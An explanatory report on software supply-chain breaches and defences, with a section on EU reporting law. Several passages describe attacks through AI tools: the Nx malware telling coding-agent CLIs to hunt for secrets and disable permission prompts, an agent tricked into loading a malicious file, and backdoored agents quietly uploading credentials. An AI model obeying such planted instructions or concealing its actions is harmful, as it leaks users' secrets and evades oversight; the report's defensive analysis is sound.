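It is still unclear how the attacker first got into Salesloft's GitHub account, a gap CyberScoop noted in September 2025. In a later summary, Salesloft said the attacker used GitHub access tokens but did not explain where they came from.

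### Gainsight and the secrets stolen through Drift

The theft may have led to a second one. Gainsight, which sells software for managing customer relationships, also connects to its customers' Salesforce accounts. According to Unit 42, Gainsight acknowledged in September 2025 that attackers had used stolen Drift tokens to get its data, including the text of some support cases.

From late October, attackers used Gainsight's tokens to enter its customers' Salesforce accounts. SiliconANGLE's *Gainsight breach compromises major tech firms’ Salesforce instances* (2025) reports that Google knew of more than 200 potentially affected accounts. ShinyHunters, the group that later published the European Commission's data, claimed 285 accounts and said it had broken into Gainsight with secrets stolen through Drift. The claim about Drift is plausible because Gainsight had already lost data in that theft,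 but its source is the group itself, through the news site BleepingComputer.

Okta was also a Gainsight customer, and again lost no data. Okta's *First Drift, now Gainsight* (2025) recommends address restrictions and describes tokens tied to a cryptographic key on the supplier's machine. A thief who copies such a token but not the key cannot use it on another computer.

### Nx, August 2025

Nx is a set of npm packages for building and testing software, with about six million installs a week. On 26 August 2025, attackers published malicious versions that searched developers' computers for secrets, partly by instructing the developers' own AI tools to do it.

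*S1ngularity* (Strumpflohner, 2025) traces the attack to commands that the attackers wrote in the title of a proposed code change. An automatic check ran the commands with the privileges of Nx's own pipeline, which gave the attackers enough access to make the release process run their code and hand over the npm publishing token. The malicious versions had no provenance attestation, which helped the maintainers recognise that they had not come from the normal pipeline. npm still let people install these versions, and they stayed available for four hours.

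The malware copied environment variables and tokens for GitHub and npm, then uploaded them to new public repositories in the victims' own GitHub accounts. It also looked for the command-line versions of Claude, Gemini and Amazon Q. If it found one, it told the tool to list files that might contain secrets and tried to switch off its permission prompts. The malware then uploaded the listed files.

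The AI search was much less effective than the ordinary code. GitGuardian (2025) found that the malware had targeted AI tools on 366 systems, but only 95 of them (26%) produced the list. Wiz's *s1ngularity's Aftermath* reports that Claude refused almost a quarter of the requests, while Gemini's default restriction to the project folder stopped almost a quarter of its searches. Many other searches covered only Nx's own folder and returned harmless files.

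Wiz found fewer than 100 valid secrets in the 20,000 files that the AI tools had selected. The whole attack leaked more than 2,000, so ordinary code found nearly all of them. Coding agents have improved greatly since 2025, so a similar search might find more now if the agent complied.

Two days after the malicious releases, attackers used the stolen GitHub tokens to make victims' private repositories public. GitGuardian counted 10,767 of these repositories and found 82,901 secrets in them, of which 11,168 were still valid. It had found 2,349 secrets in the first uploads. Wiz counted about 6,700 repositories, and neither company explains the difference.

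GitHub removed the first uploads quickly, but almost 90% of the leaked GitHub tokens still worked more than 24 hours later. The share fell to about 5% only after GitHub revoked tokens itself. Wiz contacted over 50 large organisations whose data had leaked, and most had not known about the leak. The first uploads were public, so nobody can say how many people copied the keys before GitHub removed the uploads.

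### How one Nx victim lost control of its cloud account

Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report* follows a single token stolen in the Nx attack. Mandiant investigated the case for the victim, an unnamed company, which lost control of its Amazon cloud account within 72 hours:

1. An employee opened a code editor with an Nx plugin. The plugin updated itself and ran the malware, which stole the employee's GitHub token.
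2. Two days later, an attacker used the company's GitHub environment to extract secrets from its build pipelines. These included the credentials of a service account, which is an account for programs rather than people.
3. The next day, the attacker used this account to get temporary Amazon credentials that the company intended for its deployment program.
4. The deployment program had permission to create new roles in the cloud account, so the attacker created one with full administrator rights.
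5. As an administrator, the attacker read stored files, shut down production servers and databases, and made the company's internal code public.

The company's arrangement for obtaining temporary credentials was enough to give the intruder access, even though its pipeline stored no Amazon password. The company noticed the attack three days after the first infection and removed the intruder.

Narrower permissions could have limited the damage at two points. A GitHub token that worked only for the employee's own projects would have given the attacker less of the company's GitHub environment to search. According to Google Cloud, a deployment program that could update existing systems but not create roles would have delayed the attacker or prevented the takeover. The attacker could still have tampered with the systems the program could update.

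The retailer's pipeline needs to replace the support agent with a new version. Its credentials should not let it create administrators or read the customer database, because it does not need to do either.

### Mercor, March 2026

Mercor recruits doctors, lawyers and other experts to produce training data for AI companies. Its customers include Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, according to Fortune (2026).

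Mercor has confirmed that the poisoned LiteLLM releases affected it. In a statement quoted in The Record's *Mercor confirms security incident tied to LiteLLM supply chain attack*, it said it was one of thousands of affected companies. Hartman notes that Mercor was the first organisation to publicly acknowledge being a victim of TeamPCP's campaign. Mercor also said it had contained the incident and hired outside investigators. Lawsuits followed, and Meta paused its work with the company.

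The figure of about 4 terabytes comes from Lapsus$, an extortion group that offered the data for sale. BeyondMachines' *Mercor AI Startup Hit by Supply Chain Attack via LiteLLM Compromise* lists what the group claimed to have:

| Data that Lapsus$ claimed to have | Claimed size |
|---|---|
| Source code | 939 GB |
| A user database with CVs and personal data | 211 GB |
| Stored files, including video interviews and identity documents | 3 TB |

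These sizes add up to the advertised total, but that does not prove they are accurate. Lapsus$ also published a sample that appeared to include Slack messages and support tickets. If the sample is genuine, the group had some internal data, though not necessarily everything it advertised.

It was also unclear how Lapsus$ had obtained this data, according to SC Media's *AI startup Mercor confirms security incident linked to LiteLLM supply chain attack*. LiteLLM's malware collected credentials, not video interviews. If Lapsus$ had the videos, someone must have used a credential to copy them in a separate step. That credential could have come from the LiteLLM attack.

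Mercor confirmed the incident without disclosing how many people were affected. Fortune also mentions unconfirmed reports that the thieves obtained customers' datasets and details of those customers' secret AI projects. Such data could be valuable to a rival AI company even if it contained no passwords.

### Vercel, April 2026

Vercel, which runs the skills.sh registry, hosts websites and applications for other companies. Its customers store application settings, including database passwords and keys for other services, as environment variables.

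The attack on Vercel started at Context.ai, which supplied an AI tool that a Vercel employee used. Trend Micro traces the attack to a Lumma Stealer infection there in about February 2026. Lumma Stealer steals passwords and other saved login data. The attackers then used Context.ai's OAuth tokens to enter the employee's Google Workspace account. From there they reached Vercel's internal systems and some customers' environment variables.

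A Vercel setting appears to have limited the theft. Customers can mark a variable as "sensitive", and Vercel found no evidence that the attackers had read any variables marked this way. It told affected customers to treat all other variables as exposed and replace them, according to VPNCentral's *Vercel confirms breach after Context.ai compromise exposed some customer secrets*. An affected customer who had stored a database password as an ordinary variable had to change it, even if they had never heard of Context.ai.

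Vercel disclosed the attack on 19 April but did not publish the number of affected customers. It later found a small number of additional compromised accounts. TechNadu's *Vercel Investigation Discovers More Compromised Accounts in Context.ai Breach* reports that Vercel also found some compromised customer accounts that seemed unrelated to Context.ai. Vercel warned that the compromise of Context.ai's Google app might have affected hundreds of users at many other organisations.

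### The four thefts compared

| Case | How the attackers got in | Data taken or exposed | Time from first intrusion to public report | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salesloft Drift | Salesloft's GitHub account, then customers' OAuth tokens | Salesforce records, support messages and a few mailboxes | About five months | How the attackers got into GitHub |
| Nx | A stolen npm publishing token | More than 2,000 secrets, then thousands of private repositories | Less than a day | Who copied the leaked keys |
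| Mercor | Poisoned LiteLLM releases | Possibly company and user data; Lapsus$ claims 4 TB | About a week | What Lapsus$ took, and how |
| Vercel | OAuth tokens from an employee's AI tool | Environment variables of some customers | About two months | How many customers lost data |

The time for Mercor runs from the LiteLLM attack on 24 March to the first news reports on 31 March. The time for Nx runs from the malicious releases, because the data theft began with them.

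In the Drift, Nx and Vercel attacks, the thieves took a credential from one company and used it to log in to another company's systems. Because the token was valid, the service had little basis for rejecting the login. The data they found there included more credentials, which could give them access to a third company's systems. The Mercor breach may have followed the same pattern, but the public evidence does not connect the LiteLLM malware to the files that Lapsus$ offered.

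Many victims learned of a theft only because someone else told them. Cloudflare heard from Salesforce and Salesloft, and most of the organisations that Wiz contacted first learned of it from Wiz. A company in the retailer's position might therefore not find out until the thief had finished, so the permissions on its tokens are especially important.

Only the Nx attack used an agent's autonomy. The malware gave the AI tools a goal and let them decide where to look. Without those tools, the attackers would still have obtained nearly all the secrets and the GitHub tokens that exposed the private repositories.

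The published accounts of the other three attacks do not describe a model choosing a harmful action. An ordinary contact form with Drift's tokens would have exposed the same Salesforce records, and a calendar app with the same access as Context.ai's tool could have let attackers into Vercel. If the retailer stopped using its support agent but left the agent's tokens active, a thief could still use them.

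## Which defences stop which attacks

The retailer can refuse releases that are only hours old, keep its keys away from code that does not need them, and restrict where its programs may send data. It cannot secure a supplier's release process and depends on the supplier to do that. Pinning and cooldowns have the most measurements to support them. The evidence for the other defences comes mainly from how attackers behaved in known incidents.

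### Lock files and hashes

Lock files appear to have protected many users during the LiteLLM attack. In FutureSearch's 46-minute sample, pip made 71% of the downloads of version 1.82.8 and uv made 27%, but uv made a larger share of the downloads of safe versions. FutureSearch attributes the difference to lock files, which kept builds on an earlier version.

Pinning only direct dependencies, the packages that engineers chose themselves, works much less well. In *Pinning Is Futile*, He, Vasilescu and Kästner (2025) simulated how the dependencies of npm projects would have changed over 12 months. In projects with 498 or more dependencies, about 26% of the GitHub projects studied, pinning the direct ones did not reduce exposure to malicious updates and could increase it. The researchers attribute the increase to the way npm resolves dependencies, which can install several versions of one package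 side by side. pip allows only one version of a package per environment, so the increase may not occur in Python, but a pinned Python package can still bring in unpinned ones.

A lock file also covers transitive dependencies, but only for the application that owns it. He et al. therefore also simulated pinning dependencies inside 100 important npm packages, which cut the average spread of a malicious update by nearly 30%. If npm let packages pass their full list of pinned versions on to the projects that use them, the reduction could reach 75%.

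Pinning a package to a fixed version doesn't protect a project if a person or a program later changes the pin to a malicious version. After attackers published malicious versions of Axios on 31 March 2026, at least 895 public projects upgraded to one, according to GitGuardian's *Supply chain attacks every other morning*. Dependabot made the first of these changes five minutes after the upload. Bots had opened 154 of the 214 pull requests that GitGuardian could still examine. Projects accepted 95 of the bots' requests, 50 of them through another bot.

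Exact pins did not protect projects when automated tools updated them. During the Trivy attack, an update bot called Renovate changed some projects' exact pins to malicious revisions. In a case GitGuardian investigated, an AI coding agent installed the malware when it refreshed a project's lock file during the LiteLLM attack. The project was an experiment that the company's security team did not monitor, and the infection was discovered only because of unusual load on the system.

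Specifying a PyPI package by version number without a hash also left a gap, because an attacker with a stolen publishing token could add a poisoned file to an old, trusted release. PyPI now refuses new files for releases older than 14 days, as SC Media's *GitHub and PyPI implement new security measures against supply-chain attacks* (2026) reports. No confirmed attack had exploited this gap.

### What a three-day cooldown does to 500 installs a day

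Suppose a company makes 500 fresh, unpinned installs of LiteLLM a day, spread evenly. It would install a poisoned version about 16 times in FutureSearch's 46-minute exposure window, or about 53 times in the better-supported window of 2 hours and 32 minutes. Even a company making ten such installs a day could expect about one poisoned install in the longer window, and one may be enough to lose every key in the pipeline. Real installs are not spread evenly, and this window fell in the European working day, so a European company would probably have had more poisoned installs than these figures suggest.

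A three-day cooldown would have avoided all 53, because PyPI quarantined the releases long before they were three days old. The installer would have chosen an older version. If LiteLLM had published an urgent security fix that morning, the same rule would have kept the company on the vulnerable version for three more days.

### How many past attacks a cooldown would have stopped

Nesbitt (2026) reports in *package managers need to cool down* that William Woodruff, who argued for cooldowns in November 2025, examined ten supply-chain attacks and found that eight had exposure windows of less than a week. In *Minimum Release Age is an Underrated Supply Chain Defense*, the blogger daniakash reviewed 21 well-known incidents from 2018 to 2026. By this count, a seven-day delay would have blocked 11, reduced the exposure in two and made no difference in eight.

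At least two of the 11 are doubtful. One is the attack on Trivy's pipeline step, where the attacker moved the labels, so a cooldown had no new version to delay. The other is Ledger Connect Kit, a library for cryptocurrency applications. Nesbitt (2026), in *Unfinished Work in Package Security*, explains that the affected applications fetched the latest version while running, so their developers had no update to postpone. But five of the 21 incidents did not involve a malicious package in a registry, which makes the success rate look lower than it should.

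GitHub cites a review of 21 incidents to support its three-day default cooldown. This appears to be daniakash's review, which covers the same years, but daniakash tested a seven-day delay. A malicious package that reached users of PyTorch, a machine-learning library, in December 2022 stayed available for about five days, so it would have passed a three-day cooldown.

A cooldown's success depends more on how quickly someone notices the malware than on how the attackers got in. TanStack's build system was compromised, but OpenAI's updated settings would still have blocked the download. GitHub's warning that a cooldown does little against a compromised build system is therefore too pessimistic for that attack. A cooldown fails against malware that stays hidden for longer than the delay, and attackers will have more reason to write such malware as cooldowns spread.

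### Cooldowns that were configured but did nothing

In May 2026 a contributor to Nx installed a malicious dependency that was 77 minutes old. The project had a seven-day cooldown on new packages, but it also pinned an old version of pnpm, a JavaScript package installer, that did not support the setting and ignored it. The stolen credentials contributed to a malicious release of Nx's editor extension a week later. Version 12 of both npm and pnpm now stops with an error on unrecognised settings, according to *package manager trends*, but older versions still continue running.

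A cooldown also applies only to the tools in which engineers have set it. If the retailer sets one in uv, its coding agent may still use pip and fetch the newest release. GitGuardian recommends setting the delay in every installer on the machine, including those nobody uses. Code editors have their own update rules, and Visual Studio Code delays automatic extension updates by two hours, less than the four hours for which the malicious Nx packages were available in August 2025.

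A company can avoid this patchwork by sending all downloads through its own server, which applies the delay. *Nothing Installs at Our Company Until It's a Week Old* (Jurković, 2026) describes such a setup, which refused 71 downloads in its first twelve days. The refused releases that Jurković checked were all normal. A cooldown usually holds back many harmless releases for every malicious one.

In *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects*, Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues (2026) examined 1,462 popular projects that used Dependabot. By 30 April 2026, ten months after GitHub introduced the option, only 135 (9%) had set a cooldown. Most chose seven days, and none gave it up entirely. Many set one only after an automatic checker warned them. Another project had misnamed the setting, so its cooldown had no effect. GitHub's three-day default of July 2026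 will have raised adoption far above 9%, but that default covers only the updates that Dependabot proposes, not what a developer or an agent installs directly.

### Who finds the malware if everyone waits?

Paterson objects in *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* that cooldowns work only because other people install new releases first and get hacked. The LiteLLM attack supports this objection, since engineers discovered it when their machines crashed. The agent-framework attack is evidence against it, because SafeDep flagged that malware within 22 minutes even though it caused no such crash.

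Scanners can find malware before anyone falls victim to it. *One Detector Fits All* (2025) tested a scanner on 91,949 PyPI packages over 37 days. The scanner averaged 2.48 malicious packages and about two false alarms a day. PyPI notes that most malware on its site arrives in new packages, so the result may not apply to a few malicious lines added to a popular package.

Paterson proposes that registries themselves hold each new release for a few days before offering it to anyone. Scanners could examine the release during that time, and its maintainers would receive a notice. LiteLLM's maintainers would have learned of two unauthorised releases before anybody could install them. The delay would also protect people who had never heard of cooldowns. Debian, a Linux distribution, already holds packages for two to ten days before they enter its testing version. A registry queue would still need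 a fast route for urgent fixes, and someone would have to pay the reviewers. Paterson suggests charging companies that want a quicker review.

### Urgent patches

The blogger insanitybit (2025) argues in *on dependency cooldowns* that companies often cannot safely delay installing security fixes. Attackers reached a Marimo server less than ten hours after a flaw in the software became public. If a fix comes out with the advisory, a company that waits three days to install it leaves such a server vulnerable for more than two days after the first attack. CISA warns that AI may further shorten the time between a patch's release and attacks on the flaw it fixes.

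The argument for waiting three days before installing an update is that most updates fix nothing urgent. Flaws also tend to be old when they are announced, so three more days add little to the total exposure. *Original Sin of npm* (2026) found a median of about 71 months between the first vulnerable release of an npm package and the publication of the flaw, with similar figures for medium, high and critical flaws. But attackers learn where to look once a flaw is published, so the three days after an advisory can be far more dangerous than the years before it.

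The retailer therefore needs to treat security fixes differently from other updates. Dependabot proposes them immediately and switches off the cooldown in pnpm and Yarn, another JavaScript installer, so the project's own settings do not block the fix. Renovate and Hex, the package manager for the Elixir language, can lift the delay when someone publishes an advisory against the version in use.

These exceptions depend on an advisory, so if a maintainer fixes a flaw without announcing it, the installer treats the fix as a routine release and waits. An exception can also let in a poisoned version if attackers publish one just after a genuine advisory and the installer takes the newest release. Cargo, the package manager for Rust, avoids this in its experimental cooldown by making the developer name the exact version to let through.

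A three-day cooldown without exceptions would use up all the time CISA's June directive gives US federal agencies to fix the most dangerous flaws. FedRAMP (2026), the programme that approves cloud services for US agencies, requires adoption of matching rules by 7 December 2026.

### Separate build steps and short-lived credentials

Publishers need other defences, such as separate build steps and short-lived credentials. Either one would have stopped the attack on Trivy from leading to the malicious LiteLLM releases. Dholakia and Jaff also plan to sign releases so that users can detect files that did not come from LiteLLM.

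The attack on Ultralytics, which publishes image-recognition software, shows why a publisher needs both to separate its caches and to delete old tokens. In December 2024 attackers put malicious files into the cache that its release process used, and the process then published infected packages through its authorised route. Separate caches would have stopped this. Nesbitt points out that removing stored tokens would not have. In a later wave, the attackers used an old PyPI token, which would have been useless to them if Ultralytics had deleted it when it was no longer needed.

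Pinning the steps of a build pipeline has a similar limit, because a step pinned to an exact revision may still download a script that someone can change. PyPI also recommends a setting that requires a person to approve each release before the pipeline can publish it.

The retailer doesn't publish packages, but its pipeline holds the credentials used to deploy new versions of the support agent. Its scanner and tests should run where they cannot read those credentials.

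### Signed models and fixed revisions

The publisher signs a model by computing a hash of each file and signing the list of hashes. The retailer's software checks the signature before loading the model. An attacker who took over the abandoned ClearMail name could upload a new model but could not sign it as ClearMail. The retailer must accept only ClearMail's signature, because the attacker could produce a valid signature under another identity.

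A fixed revision would also block the takeover, but it would block genuine updates too. A signature lets the retailer accept a new version from the same publisher. Either check must cover the configuration and the chat template as well as the weights.

Neither check reveals what happened before publication. *Artificial intelligence and machine learning Supply chain risks and mitigations*, joint guidance from New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC-NZ) with the US National Security Agency (NSA) and other partners, makes this point about signed datasets, and it applies equally to models. The guidance also recommends weight-only file formats (safetensors is one) and finds that they rarely have significant downsides.

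### Inventories that include models

NCSC-NZ advises organisations to keep a software bill of materials, which lists the components in a program, and an AI bill of materials, which also covers its AI components. For the retailer, a useful entry would give a model's publisher, exact revision and file hashes, and the agent that uses it.

An inventory does not block an attack, but it helps a company find out whether it was affected and which keys to replace. Most of the organisations that Wiz contacted after the Nx attack had not known this. The inventory needs to include build tools, because a list of LiteLLM's product dependencies would have left out Trivy, the build tool through which the attackers gained access.

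Agents also make such lists harder to keep complete. For example, the coding agent that installed the malicious LiteLLM did so in an unmonitored experiment. TechInformed cites a Cloud Security Alliance survey in which 82% of enterprises had AI agents in their systems that they had not known about, though Token Security, which commissioned the survey, has an interest in a high number.

### Credential brokers

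A credential broker holds keys on behalf of other programs. To issue a refund, the support agent sends the request to the broker, which adds the payment key and passes the request on. A malicious package inside the agent framework would then have no payment key to copy. It could still send refund requests to the broker while running, so the broker should enforce the $100 limit itself.

Some systems give the program a temporary key instead of making the request on the program's behalf. This offers less protection because malware can also request a key, as the agent-framework malware did from Azure's token service.

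A broker, such as LiteLLM's gateway for model keys, also becomes a target. The retailer should therefore run its broker on a separate machine with as few packages as possible, and update it with particular care.

An agent's own caution cannot replace this separation. Nesbitt describes a demonstration by the security researcher Johann Rehberger in which a coding agent refused to run a suspicious program from an archive, but then wrote a small Python program in the same folder. When this program ran, Python loaded a malicious file from the archive in place of a standard component. The program still produced the right answer, so the agent had no obvious sign that anything was wrong. If the agent had had no access to credentials, the malicious file could not have stolen any.

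### Limits on outgoing connections

The retailer's support agent needs to contact only the model gateway, the mailbox, the payment provider, the database and the parcel carrier. A firewall can block every other address, which prevents malicious code from sending stolen keys to an attacker's server.

A list of allowed outbound domains would have blocked the LiteLLM payload, which sent its data to a domain that no customer needed. It would also have blocked the agent-framework malware, unless a company had allowed webhook.site. It would have worked less well against the Trivy and Nx malware, which could send data to GitHub, a site that build pipelines usually have to reach.

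A list of approved addresses does not block harmful messages sent through an approved service. postmark-mcp sent its secret copies through the same email service as the genuine messages. An agent that searches the web is even harder to confine, because a backdoored model can hide customer data in a search request. The retailer could give web access to a separate agent that cannot read customer records. In the Drift attack, the thieves exported data directly from Salesforce, so limits on a customer's own network would not have helped. Okta's address restriction worked because it applied to connections to Salesforce.

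### Tests before a model update

The retailer's own tests of a new snapshot can miss rare faults if they use too few cases. If a new version mishandles one email in a hundred, a test with 50 emails has only a 39% chance of revealing the fault. With 300 emails, the chance rises to about 95%.

The tests should record which tools the agent uses as well as what it writes, because the agents in the SilentCall experiment uploaded credentials without mentioning it. The tests should also include customers who insist on refunds they are not owed.

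### The defences compared

The table assumes that each defence was in place and working at the time of the attack.

| Defence | Stops | Limits | Does not affect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lock file with hashes | LiteLLM, TanStack: a build from an earlier lock file keeps the old version | Trivy: pinning the pipeline step defeats moved labels, but the step may download other code | AIR's skill: only the linked web page changes |
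| Three-day cooldown | LiteLLM, agent-framework: PyPI blocked the releases within hours | postmark-mcp: it was available for up to eight days, so a delay prevents only some installs | Trivy's moved labels: there is no new version to delay |
| Separate build steps | Theft of LiteLLM's publishing token: the scanner cannot read it | TanStack, Cline: the jobs must also stop sharing a cache | Drift: the thieves took tokens from a cloud account |
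| Short-lived publishing credentials | Use of LiteLLM's token days after the theft: it has expired | Cline: there is no stored token, but the shared cache remains | TanStack: the malware used the token at once |
| Fixed model revision or required signature | Takeover of an abandoned model name: the files or the signature do not match | Altered chat templates: the check must cover the template and start from a clean copy | Backdoors trained in by the publisher: the files are genuine |
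| Inventory | None: it blocks nothing | LiteLLM: the company finds affected systems and replaces keys sooner | The first theft: the malware has already run |
| Credential broker | ClawHub's fake weather skill: the agent has no file of keys to steal | agent-framework: stored keys are out of reach, but the malware can request cloud tokens | Poisoned LiteLLM gateway: the gateway is itself the broker |
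| Limits on outgoing connections | LiteLLM, agent-framework: the receiving address is not on the list | Trivy: the malware can fall back on GitHub | postmark-mcp: the copies leave through the real email service |
| Tests before a model update | A faulty update like GPT-4o's: the retailer keeps the old snapshot if its tests cover flattery | Weaker resistance to prompt injection: small changes escape the tests | SilentCall's backdoor: the trigger date has not arrived |

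The retailer could start with a hashed lock file and a cooldown, which take little effort and would have kept out most of the poisoned packages. Next it could narrow what its keys allow and where its programs can connect, which would still help if malicious code got in. GitGuardian suggests adding honeytokens, fake credentials that raise an alarm when someone uses them. They do not prevent theft, but they might let the retailer discover one itself instead of hearing about it from an outsider.

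### Official guidance for agents

*Careful Adoption of Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI) Services*, published on 1 May 2026 by CISA, the NSA and agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK (CISA, 2026), has a section on managing third-party components. TechInformed notes that it covers packages an agent loads while running. Ordinary purchasing checks miss these because the agent may choose them months after the company has approved the product.

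NIST, the US standards body, and OWASP, a software security non-profit, provide common terms for these risks. NCSC-NZ matches many of the risks in its guidance to NIST's classification of attacks on machine learning, and refers readers to OWASP's Top 10 for LLM Applications for problems specific to language models.

According to the NSA, the May guidance recommends introducing agents step by step, with close monitoring and human oversight. The retailer could at first let the support agent only draft refunds and have an employee send them. The agent would then hold no payment key that a poisoned package or a bad model update could steal or misuse while the engineers were still learning how the agent behaves.

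## What the law requires after a compromise

Official guidance on securing agents is voluntary for most private companies, but several laws require them to report a compromise, sometimes within 24 hours. Whether a company must report, and to whom, depends on its role.

Suppose the retailer had bought its support agent from a software company instead of building it. Suppose it also answered support email for a kettle maker and held that company's customer list. If a poisoned package ran in the agent, these would be the main duties under EU law:

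| Role | In the example | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Maintainer of the component | The project that published the package | None for an unpaid individual; reporting from December 2027 for an organisation that supports free software; reporting already for a company that sells the software |
| Seller of the agent product | The software company | Report to the authorities if customers install the agent; tell customers if it holds their data |
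| Company that deploys the agent | The retailer | Notify the data protection authority, and sometimes the people affected |
| Company whose data was held | The kettle maker | The same as the retailer, once the retailer has told it |

### Reporting under the Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act (*Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2024) sets security requirements for software and connected devices on the EU market. Manufacturers have had to report certain events since 11 September 2026. A manufacturer is anyone who markets a product under their own name. A company that assembles an agent from other people's packages and sells it is therefore the manufacturer of the whole agent, but a retailer that builds an agent only for its own use is not a manufacturer.

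Manufacturers must report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents. The European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page sets out the steps:

- an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware
- a fuller notification within 72 hours of becoming aware
- a final report, due 14 days after a fix is available for a vulnerability, or one month after the notification for a severe incident

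Manufacturers file these reports on an online platform that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, opened on 11 September. Each report goes to a national incident response team and to ENISA at the same time. According to ENISA's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a corporate group needs to file only one report per event. A seller with no office in the EU must also report. *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, from Ireland's National Cyber Security Centre, warns manufacturers not to delay the early warning while they finish a technical analysis.

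The manufacturer must also inform affected users, and all users where appropriate, but the Act doesn't set a deadline in hours for this. If the manufacturer is slow, the national team may inform users itself.

A manufacturer that fails to report can face a fine of up to €15 million or 2.5% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard. Micro and small enterprises are exempt from fines for missing the 24-hour deadline, but not for missing the later deadlines.

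### Why a poisoned package is usually a severe incident

A vulnerability is actively exploited if there is reliable evidence that an attacker has used it in a system without the owner's permission. The accidental flaws in Langflow and Marimo would fit this definition, because attackers used them to break into servers.

An incident is severe if it has led, or could lead, to malicious code entering or running in the product or in a user's systems. The European Union gives the example of an attacker who inserts malicious code into the channel a manufacturer uses to release security updates. The LiteLLM attack closely resembles this example. The definition also covers an incident in which a seller's agent contained the poisoned LiteLLM, because the malicious code ran in the seller's product. NCSC Ireland confirms that manufacturers must report severe incidents in third-party components once they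 know their own product is affected.

A seller that shipped a poisoned version would probably have to report it even if no customer had run the program yet, because an incident is reportable if it could lead to malicious code running. An accidental flaw becomes reportable only when someone exploits it. If the seller chose the wrong category, the deadlines for the first two reports would be the same, but the deadline for the final report would be different.

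An attack on a seller's staff may also count as a severe incident. If attackers stole a company's app-signing keys, the kind OpenAI replaced after the TanStack attack, the theft might qualify even if they had not changed any product.

### When the 24 hours begin

The Commission published non-binding guidance on the Act on 27 July 2026. Under this guidance, a manufacturer counts as aware once an initial assessment gives it a reasonable degree of certainty. *The new CRA guidance in practice* (2026), by the security consultancy SCHUTZWERK, reduces the assessment of a flawed component to three questions: whether the product contains the vulnerable code, whether an attacker can reach that code in the product, and whether someone has exploited it there. If any answer is no, the manufacturer does not have to report the flaw. Manufacturers would therefore not have to report most of the dependency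 alerts that Li and colleagues studied on ClawHub, because agent input could not reach the faulty code.

A manufacturer must assess warnings without delay, so leaving one unread does not give it more time. It should also record when it reached reasonable certainty. According to cyberresilienceact.eu's unofficial guide, *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (2026), the reporting platform did not store that time at launch. ENISA's *Single Reporting Platform (SRP)* page mentions an upgrade on 4 November, which may have changed this.

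Manufacturers do not have to report exploitation they knew about before 11 September 2026. If they learn of exploitation on or after that date, they must report it, even if the flaw is years old and they no longer support the product.

### Open-source projects and registries

The Act places no duties on individuals who give a package away or who only contribute code to someone else's project. Hosting software does not in itself make a registry responsible for it, so PyPI would not have to report a poisoned package merely because it was available there.

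The Act has lighter rules for open-source software stewards, which are organisations, such as foundations, that give sustained support to free software intended for commercial use. A company can be both a steward and a manufacturer. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a law firm's summary of the guidance, explains that a company with free and paid editions of its software has a steward's duties for the free one.

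Stewards must have a security policy and cooperate with the authorities. They must also report exploited vulnerabilities in software they help develop, and severe incidents that affect the development systems they provide. Authorities cannot fine them under the Act. Their reporting duties begin on 11 December 2027, because the article on stewards is not among the parts of the Act that apply early. ENISA gave this date in its October answers, but its July *CRA Single Reporting Platform Factsheet* lists stewards alongside manufacturers without giving them a later start date.

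For the next year, if attackers poisoned a foundation's package, companies that had sold products containing it might have to report within 24 hours, but the foundation would not.

The attack on Microsoft's agent-framework in November 2026 came after the reporting duty took effect. Whether Microsoft had to report it depends partly on whether the free package counts as commercial. Orrick notes that free software can count if its publisher uses it to make money from other products or services, and Microsoft sells cloud services for running AI. If the link between the package and those services is too weak, Microsoft may be only a steward, with no reporting duty yet. The authorities keep reports confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether Microsoft filed one.

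### Installed and hosted agents

The Act covers software that customers obtain and run on their own systems. Addleshaw Goddard explains that it generally does not cover software that customers only access remotely. If the retailer used its purchased agent only through a website, the seller would have nothing to report under the Act.

Many products combine installed software with a cloud service. For example, a coding agent may be a program on the engineer's laptop that relies on the seller's cloud service. That service counts as part of the product if the seller developed it and the program needs it for any of its functions. Another company's hosted model would normally not count, because the seller did not develop it.

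Orrick adds that a build pipeline is not part of the product either. An attack on a pipeline can still be a severe incident if it puts the product's users at risk.

### What waits until December 2027

From 11 December 2027 manufacturers must also check the components they use, fix flaws without delay and provide free security updates, normally for at least five years. They may not put a product with known exploitable vulnerabilities on the market. If they find a flaw in someone else's component, they must tell its maintainer. Products on the market by that date are exempt from these requirements unless the manufacturer substantially modifies them.

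The component checks would probably not have stopped the LiteLLM attack. The European Union suggests looking at a component's update history, searching vulnerability databases or running extra security tests. LiteLLM had a long update history, and no database could have listed the poisoned versions within minutes of their release. A security test of the new files might have caught them.

Manufacturers must also draw up a software bill of materials, but it need only cover top-level dependencies. A minimal list would therefore omit LiteLLM if it was installed only as a dependency of another package.

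A more useful requirement is that manufacturers release security fixes separately from new features where technically feasible. Customers could then install a fix immediately and still apply a cooldown to other updates.

### Personal data and the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, applies to both installed and hosted agents. A controller decides why and how to use personal data, and a processor handles the data on a controller's behalf. The retailer is the controller for its own customers' data and a processor for the kettle maker's list. A seller that hosts the agent is the retailer's processor. If the agent runs only on the retailer's servers and the seller has no access to the data, the seller is usually neither a controller nor a processor.

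Article 32 of the GDPR requires controllers and processors to take security measures that suit the risk. A successful attack does not by itself prove that their measures were inadequate. A company would have more trouble defending its measures if the agent had access to all the company's mailboxes but needed only one. Controllers must also use only processors that offer sufficient guarantees of security, and must have a written contract with them.

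After a breach of personal data, the controller has 72 hours from becoming aware of it to notify its data protection authority, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. If the risk is high, the controller must also tell the people affected without undue delay. A processor must inform the controller without undue delay, but the law sets no limit in hours. In Guidelines 9/2022, EU data protection authorities treat a controller as aware once its processor has told it. A slow processor can therefore delay every later warning, so the retailer should agree on a fixed limit with the seller, such as 24 hours.

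Stolen credentials are harder to assess. A key for a language model may expose no personal data, but a database password could expose every customer's records. The retailer would have to find out whether someone had used the password, and without logs it might be unable to rule this out.

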